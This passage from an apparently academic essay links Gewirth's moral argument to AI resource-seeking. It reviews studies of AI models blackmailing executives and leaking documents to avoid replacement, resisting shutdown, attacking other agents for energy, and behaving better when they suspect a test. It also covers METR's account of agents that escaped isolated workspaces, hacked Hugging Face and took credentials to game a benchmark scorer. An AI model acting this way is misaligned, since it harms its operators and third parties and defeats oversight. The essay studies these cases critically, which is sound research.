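Now suppose the system has only eight processors left and will shut down for good without more power. Basic goods are at stake on both sides. The villagers need not give up their water, since they would lose something comparable, and the system may not take it from them. But if they could keep the system running by turning off the pool heater, and it had no other way to survive, they would owe it that help. The principle thus gives an agent a much stronger claim to survive than to grow.

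A real system, or the company that runs it, would be more likely to outbid the village for electricity than to take it by force, but the pumps would still stop. Gewirth's later book deals with such threats, which arise from economic conditions rather than from one person attacking another. On his account, the state would have to ensure that the village had water, perhaps by reserving some electricity for the village or by taxing the system's owners to pay for the water.

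### Williams's objection

All these limits depend on Stage II. Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that this stage fails. He was willing to accept that an agent necessarily wants its basic freedom. He also agreed that if being an agent were enough to give one person a right, it would give every agent the same right. But he denied that the agent has to claim any right.

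His main objection is that one agent's reasons are not automatically reasons for anyone else. The carpenter needs her van, so she has a reason to stop people taking it. A thief can understand this and still ask why her need should give *him* a reason to leave it alone. If he says that he needs a van too, she can ask the same question. They are equally rational, and neither has to defer to the other's need.

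Williams also thought the agent could refuse to make any rule about interference. She can't consistently give others a right to take her freedom, but she can want them not to take it while regarding the act as neither permitted nor forbidden. If so, the third line of Gewirth's argument does not follow.

Beyleveld replies that Williams has answered a different argument, one that begins from what an agent wants. In the Gewirthian argument, Albert must accept that he ought to defend his freedom and well-being because he is an agent, and that Brenda ought to defend hers for the same reason. Being an agent also gives Albert sole authority over whether he gives these goods up, so he must accept that Brenda has the same authority over hers. If he took them against her will, he would be deciding something that he must accept is hers to decide.

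Beyleveld argues that Albert can't take Brenda's food and then say she has no duty to defend it because she no longer can. She would have no such duty if an earthquake had destroyed the food, but an earthquake has no will. Albert can't hold that the decision belongs to Brenda alone while allowing his own choice to override hers.

Beyleveld also answers the suggestion that interference might be neither permitted nor forbidden. Albert must oppose interference that he has not agreed to, but if he regarded it as neither permitted nor forbidden, he would be free not to oppose it. Beyleveld argues that the only consistent position is that other people ought not to interfere.

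The reply shows that the same reason applies to every agent, but it is less clear that this reason requires every agent to do the same thing. Two goalkeepers both ought to keep the ball out of their own nets, for the same reason, but it doesn't follow that either should want her own team to stop shooting. Each must also oppose the other side's shots, yet she needn't think that the other side ought not to take them. Both teams have agreed to play, so the example doesn't settle what agents owe each other outside the game. But it does show that "every agent ought to defend its own goods" can be true without implying "no agent ought to take another's". Beyleveld needs Brenda's authority over what she does with her food to include authority over what Albert does with it, but Williams can accept that she has the first kind of authority without accepting that she has the second.

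If Williams is right, an agent can accept everything in Stage I and still recognise no moral limit on what it takes. The planning system could understand that the villagers need their water, agree that they have every reason to defend it, and cut off the pumps anyway. Stage I would not require this, since it also allows the system not to grow. But the system would hold back only because of the effort and resources required, the risk of retaliation or some other value it held.

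Beyleveld has a further argument for agents that do hold such a value. Suppose Albert already accepts that he must treat other agents' necessary commitments as his own. He must then grant them rights to freedom and well-being, even if Stage II fails. Beyleveld uses this to argue that Stage II succeeds after all, but the argument is more convincing when limited to people who already care about others impartially. Designers could try to build a machine with that commitment, but its restraint would then come from the value they gave it and not from agency alone.

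### Trying to bind machines by the argument

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposes using Gewirth's principle as a safeguard against artificial general intelligence. He calculates that humanity needs a safeguard that makes no more than one error in 10^64 logical operations. Because physicists know most physical constants to only nine or ten significant digits, he concludes that no physical lock could be reliable enough. He therefore turns to mathematics. No machine can square the circle with a ruler and compass, however intelligent it is and whatever its goals, and people can know this without knowing anything else about the machine. He hopes to bind machines to ethical principles in the same way.

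But a theorem about circles shows that the construction is impossible, whereas a proof of Gewirth's principle would show only that certain conduct is inconsistent. A machine that accepted the proof could still cut off the village's water. Kornai recognises this difficulty, observing that people live with contradictions all the time and that the pain of doing so is "relatively mild". He suggests that more rational machines would restrain less rational ones, and he hopes for a further theorem showing that machines that reject the principle reason less effectively than those that accept it. He describes this part of his proposal as speculative.

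A machine would also have to recognise people as agents. Kornai notes that humans have often denied other humans' rights by calling them subhuman, and a machine might judge us the same way. He suggests building the ability to recognise agents deep into the machine, or proving that any rational agent ought to acquire it. He also suggests that people treat one another better, since a higher intelligence would have little reason to respect a species that lets its own members starve.

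Kornai wanted a version of Gewirth's argument that a computer could check. In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) produced one with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs step by step, and they added a stronger version the following April. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) report that an ordinary laptop can verify the proof in under a second. They say they chose Gewirth's theory to demonstrate their method and do not aim to defend it.

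Making Gewirth's argument valid required adding premises he had left unstated. One concerns what it means to interfere with something. Another replaces the rule that "ought" implies "can" with the rule that if something ought to be so, it ought to be possible. The most important for Williams's objection is that if something is necessarily good for an agent, then it ought to be so, if it can be. In the formal notation, "good" always means good *for* a particular agent, but "ought" is not tied to anyone. The premise therefore allows the step from "my freedom is necessarily good for me" to "it ought to be the case that I have my freedom", and the duty of others not to interfere follows a few lines later. Williams could accept that the proof is valid and reject this premise.

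The formal proof also makes recognising other agents easier than it would be in practice. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller assume that being an agent is an essential property of every agent, and the computer then derives that each agent counts as an agent from every other agent's point of view. A real machine would have to work out from what it saw and heard whether the villagers were agents, and it could be wrong even if its logic contained no errors.

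*Safety without alignment* considers whether a machine would act on the proof. Kornai and colleagues call this "Hume's problem", after the philosopher's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. They expect advanced systems to combine a part that reasons by strict logic with a part that learns from experience and has something like drives. Either part could control the other. They propose to test different designs in a closed environment where a system can produce only verified proofs, so it can't manufacture paperclips. Its tasks would progress from simple formulas to word problems, mathematical theorems and finally moral reasoning. These tests could show whether a system can follow Gewirth's argument, but they would be weaker evidence about what it would do outside that environment, where ignoring the argument could bring it more resources.

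Kornai and colleagues expect a "safety dividend" because a more rational system would be more firmly committed to the principle. This dividend depends on the argument being sound as well as on reason being in control. If Stage II has the gap that Williams describes, a more rational system would be more likely to find it, and safety based on the argument could weaken as the system improved.

People can also apply Gewirth's principle to their own treatment of machines, without relying on a machine to accept it. Beyleveld and the legal scholar Shaun Pattinson have developed rules for cases where nobody can be sure whether something is an agent. If an AI system behaves as though it has purposes, the cautious course is to treat it as an agent, because wrongly denying its agency could violate its rights. But this precaution is overridden if it creates a greater risk of harm to beings who are more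 likely to be agents. People may therefore shut a system down, contain it or remove some of its privileges when its continued operation threatens human safety, if no milder measure would be enough. In the village, they could cut the system's power to keep the pumps running, whether or not it accepted their right to the water.

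## Telling maintenance from expansion in the behaviour of AI agents

Omohundro predicted that capable systems will protect themselves and gather resources. Protecting what one has and gathering more are different behaviours, and only the second could be evidence of unbounded acquisition. This distinction matters for two cases, either of which might seem to confirm his prediction. In experiments, AI agents have resisted being replaced, and in July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's computers.

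### Five questions about an incident

A reader can usually find out which of the two an agent was doing by asking:

1. What did the agent have before? This includes computing power, money, access and running time, at the level where it normally operates.
2. What did its task require, and what did the agent believe it required?
3. Did the agent keep what it had, restore something it had lost, or increase its means?
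4. Did it stop once it had what the task needed, or did something else stop it?
5. Do its instructions or its training explain the act better than the usefulness of what it gained?

Suppose the supermarket's delivery program, which normally runs on 64 processors, rents 20 more overnight. If 20 of the old ones had failed, it was restoring its capacity. If the chain had opened new shops and the plan now took 84 processors to finish by six, it expanded, but only as far as its task required. If 64 were still enough, it took more than it needed, and we should look at what it did the next night. We should also read its instructions, because a manager may have told it to finish as early as possible.

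Training can also explain why an agent gathers things, as it did for the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad mentions another agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It learned to chop as fast as it could, and went on to deforest places where trees were scarcer. Someone who didn't know how it was trained might conclude that it wanted unlimited wood.

### Sixteen models facing replacement

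In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 16 language models from several developers the role of Alex, an assistant that handles a fictional company's email. Alex reads that an executive will replace it later that day and that he is having an affair. The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail seemed the only way to prevent the replacement. They ran each model 100 times and counted how often it attempted blackmail.

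They varied two possible motives separately: the threat of replacement, and a conflict of goals in which Alex had instructions to serve American interests while the company was adopting a more global outlook. To test the conflict without the threat, they used a different temptation, in which a supposed rival company that shared Alex's goal asked for confidential documents and the emails guaranteed that nobody would replace or restrict Alex.

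| Model | Threat and conflict: blackmail | Threat alone: blackmail | Conflict alone: leaking documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

With neither motive present, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run of one model ended in a leak.

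The blackmail is a good candidate for maintenance. Continued operation is a basic good for Alex, since a decommissioned system can't act, and a successful threat would only have preserved the position Alex already had. The leaks were neither maintenance nor expansion, because nothing threatened Alex in that scenario and the emails made clear that leaking would not increase its influence in the company. The models that leaked were serving the goal in their instructions against their employer's interests, so the leaks are evidence of how far a model will go to achieve an end, but little evidence of how it values means.

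GPT-4.1 often blackmailed when it had a goal to protect and almost never when it faced only replacement, as one would expect of an agent that values its survival as a means. Claude Opus 4's rate fell only from 96 to 86 per cent, which is harder to explain in the same way. When the threat of replacement was the only motive, Alex had no assigned goal, and the emails said its successor had the same priorities and performed better. An agent that wanted to survive only to serve the company should have accepted the change.

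The models' written reasoning suggests several explanations. Some argued that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Others doubted the description of the successor, or distrusted the executive because of the affair. Some simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects a combination of causes and does not say how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive.

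The rates also depended heavily on wording. Telling Claude Opus 4 directly not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. In another version, the researchers asked it to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it decided the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it decided it was being evaluated. The researchers had also revised the scenario repeatedly to make two of the Claude models misbehave. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use, but they show that a threat to a model's operation can be enough to cause it.

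### Models that keep working when told of a shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which some leading models found ways to keep solving maths problems after being warned that they were about to be shut down. The models were preserving a chance to continue that they already had, and a simple explanation is that they had been told to solve the problems. Thorstad reports that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. The resistance also disappeared when they explained that the model was being shut down because a more capable system would replace it.

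A small change to the experiment would help to distinguish the goal of finishing a task from the goal of surviving. The researchers could announce the shutdown after the last problem, when a model whose only goal was to finish would have no reason to resist.

The promise of a better successor ended the resistance here but not in Alex's case. One difference is that nobody asked Alex to accept its replacement. It found out from other people's email. Thorstad's example of his dog shows why this could matter. The dog likes to eat disgusting things on walks, but once he asks it to drop them, it prefers to obey. A model might similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. Experimenters should therefore test a model both with and without such a request before concluding that it resists shutdown in general.

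Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad also describes, measure an agent's interest in its own survival separately from its skill. They train simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing certain buttons makes the game last longer. One score measures how well an agent collects coins in the time it has, and another measures whether it is neutral about how long the game lasts. An agent can do well on both, so it can be competent at a task without trying to last longer.

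According to Fortune (2026), researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses gave seven models a task that would result in the shutdown of another AI model. Fortune presents the results as a sign of insubordination. A model that protects a peer is maintaining its own capacity only if it expects the peer to be useful to it.

### Agents that gather energy

These experiments gave the models little opportunity to take more than they had. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language models on a 30-by-30 grid where they could gather as much energy as they found. An agent used 1 unit of energy per step when standing still and 2 when moving. Each energy source supplied 50 units, and an agent that ran out died. The researchers explained these rules to the agents but did not instruct them to survive.

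An agent in this world has to take some energy just to stay as it is, so gathering energy is maintenance up to a point. In a test with a single agent, GPT-4.1 gathered nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps, about seven times the most it could have spent (400 units, by moving at every step). This is weaker evidence of expansion beyond need than it may seem, because the agent had no task and was not told when the test would end. Given the information it had, it might have needed energy for thousands of steps. Collecting energy also took very little effort, and the grid resembles many games in which the goal is to collect things, so the model may have been repeating a pattern from its training data.

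The best evidence about stopping comes from a larger test, with two energy-rich areas and a limit of 60 agents. Agents running GPT-4.1-mini stopped exploring once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while agents running GPT-4o kept exploring. Both had the same needs and opportunities, so the difference probably came from the models rather than the requirements of agency. Exploring is also weak evidence of a desire for more energy, because moving used energy twice as fast as standing still.

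Reproducing used 150 units of energy. When agents could reproduce freely, most did so soon after they had that much, although a substantial minority built up larger reserves first. Each birth reduced the parent's energy, while the population grew exponentially. Whether this counts as expansion depends on whether we consider one agent or the whole family.

Masumori and Ikegami also tested extreme scarcity by placing two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Either could kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy instead. An attack could gain at most about 20 units, enough to stand still for 20 more steps, so it seems more like an attempt to stay alive than hoarding.

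When the researchers added a sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not change. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that the researchers ran only six trials of each kind. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the sentence and one with it, and a gap that large would occur about 8 per cent of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

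In a final test, agents were told to fetch treasure, and in one version they had to cross a lethal poison zone to reach it. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both versions. An agent that cared only about the treasure would have no reason to turn back if it could get there before it died. The models that turned back seemed to value staying alive for some reason other than getting the treasure, but staying alive is still a form of maintenance.

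### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents mentioned earlier gained a great deal they had not started with. They targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did and why. METR evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that build them. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought.

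Each agent started with a limited budget and its own workspace, which was supposed to be isolated. Its task came from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The instructions ruled out any other approach, so the agents had no legitimate need for outside access. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. About 1,200 of the agents nevertheless found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Along the way, they plainly expanded beyond what they had at the start, gaining wider internet access, other people's credentials and the use of other people's computers.

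The investigators used AI systems to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer that would grade their work, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
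| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent mainly wanted to understand the scorer. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, most of the agents wanted access specifically to pass a test that many of them believed they couldn't pass honestly.

The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials are closer to what Omohundro described. The investigators found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something interesting to share. Some reasoned that more general capabilities would be useful to the group. Of the cases here, this is the best evidence that AI agents sometimes seek additive goods before they have a definite use for them.

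The agents also took more than they needed because they misunderstood their situation. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes in a summary under the same title that the agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours. They distrusted this method because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR could tell, the scorer did not check this, so the agents could have got a perfect score without accessing Hugging Face. Like Bostrom's machine that keeps recounting its paperclips, they kept acquiring means because they were unsure that they had succeeded.

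There is some evidence that the agents wanted access less when it did not help them, but none that they would have stopped on their own. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when others found nothing there that could help it replace the software it had to attack. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget. Many agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators think something outside probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, and some of them went back to attacking one of OpenAI's own systems and gained control of it.

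Self-preservation explains little of this behaviour. Some agents risked or gave up their own runs to gather information for the others. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, but agreed to end its run after reasoning that its chances were close to zero. An agent that valued its budget or continued operation for its own sake is unlikely to have done this.

Training may explain some of the cooperation. One researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, although METR did not investigate whether this caused the cooperation. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran the same research model, which OpenAI described as highly persistent. The 700 attackers are therefore closer to one example of how a persistent model behaves in a large group than to 700 independent examples of how agents behave.

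### Why no incident can show an unlimited appetite

An agent can be desperate to keep what it has without wanting more, just as a man who fights off a burglar may not want his neighbours' property. Even determined resistance to shutdown is therefore no evidence that an agent wants unlimited resources. An agent that does seek more may want only a fixed amount.

Every test also offers a limited amount for a limited time. If an agent takes all 100 units available, it might, with more available, have stopped at 101, at a million or never. A longer test with more units would rule out some of these possibilities, but the agent could still have a stopping point higher than the test reached. Researchers can therefore learn that an agent has a stopping point if they see it stop, but they can't establish by observation alone that it has none.

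An agent that stops may not have reached a stopping point of its own. It may have run out of budget, or it may suspect that someone is watching. The second is a real possibility, because Claude Opus 4 behaved much better when it believed it was in a test.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The following experiment is an illustration with invented numbers. An agent has the 40 units of computing power its task needs, and it may take up to 400 more before it starts work. Completing the task earns 1,000 points, and each extra unit taken subtracts 1 point. The experimenters tell the agent this and that leftover units are worthless. They then vary the threat of loss, the penalty for taking units and the presence of a rival.

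The table gives the number of extra units each explanation predicts. "Maintenance" means keeping or restoring the 40 units without preparing for future losses, and "insurance" means taking as many spares as are worth acquiring.

| Situation | Maintenance | Insurance | Unbounded acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing threatens the 40 units | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Four units have already failed | 4 | 4 | 400 |
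| Each unit has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during the work | 0 | 12 | 400 |
| The same risk, but extra units are free | 0 | up to 400 | 400 |
| A rival with 60 units can seize those of any agent that holds fewer | 0 | 20 | 400 |

The figure of 12 follows from the same reasoning as the spares for ten servers. The twelfth spare is worth about 2.3 points, but the thirteenth is worth only 0.9, which is less than the points spent on it. Even if the task earned a million points, an agent that took spares only as insurance would take just 19, so one that took 400 would not just be insuring itself.

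When taking units loses an agent no points, it is almost impossible to tell whether the agent is insuring itself or acquiring without limit, because another spare always helps slightly. But acquiring real resources can take time or provoke a response, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, so experimenters would learn most by deducting a small number of points for each unit. They could then raise the deduction to 5 points, so that taking 400 units would lose twice as many points as the task earns. An agent that still took them all would have to want them for something besides its score, unless it had misunderstood the rules.

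Varying the rival's size shows whether an agent's holdings depend on the danger it faces. An agent that wanted insurance would take 20 extra units if the rival had 60, 60 extra if the rival had 100, and none if the rival left before the start. An unbounded acquirer would take 400 in each case.

The experimenters would need hundreds of trials with several unrelated models. They should vary how they describe the units, since a model might collect "coins" out of habit but leave "processors" alone. In some trials, they should raise the limit from 400 to 4,000 to see whether an agent that took all 400 units would take all 4,000.

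If a model took everything on offer in every situation, the experimenters would still not know whether this came from its agency or its goal. They could test this by giving the same model an endless task, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, with points for every digit. If the model took only a few spares for the 40-unit task but everything it could for pi, its goal would explain the difference. If it took everything for both, the experimenters should look next at its training, because the 40-unit task gives an agent no reason to acquire 400 more.
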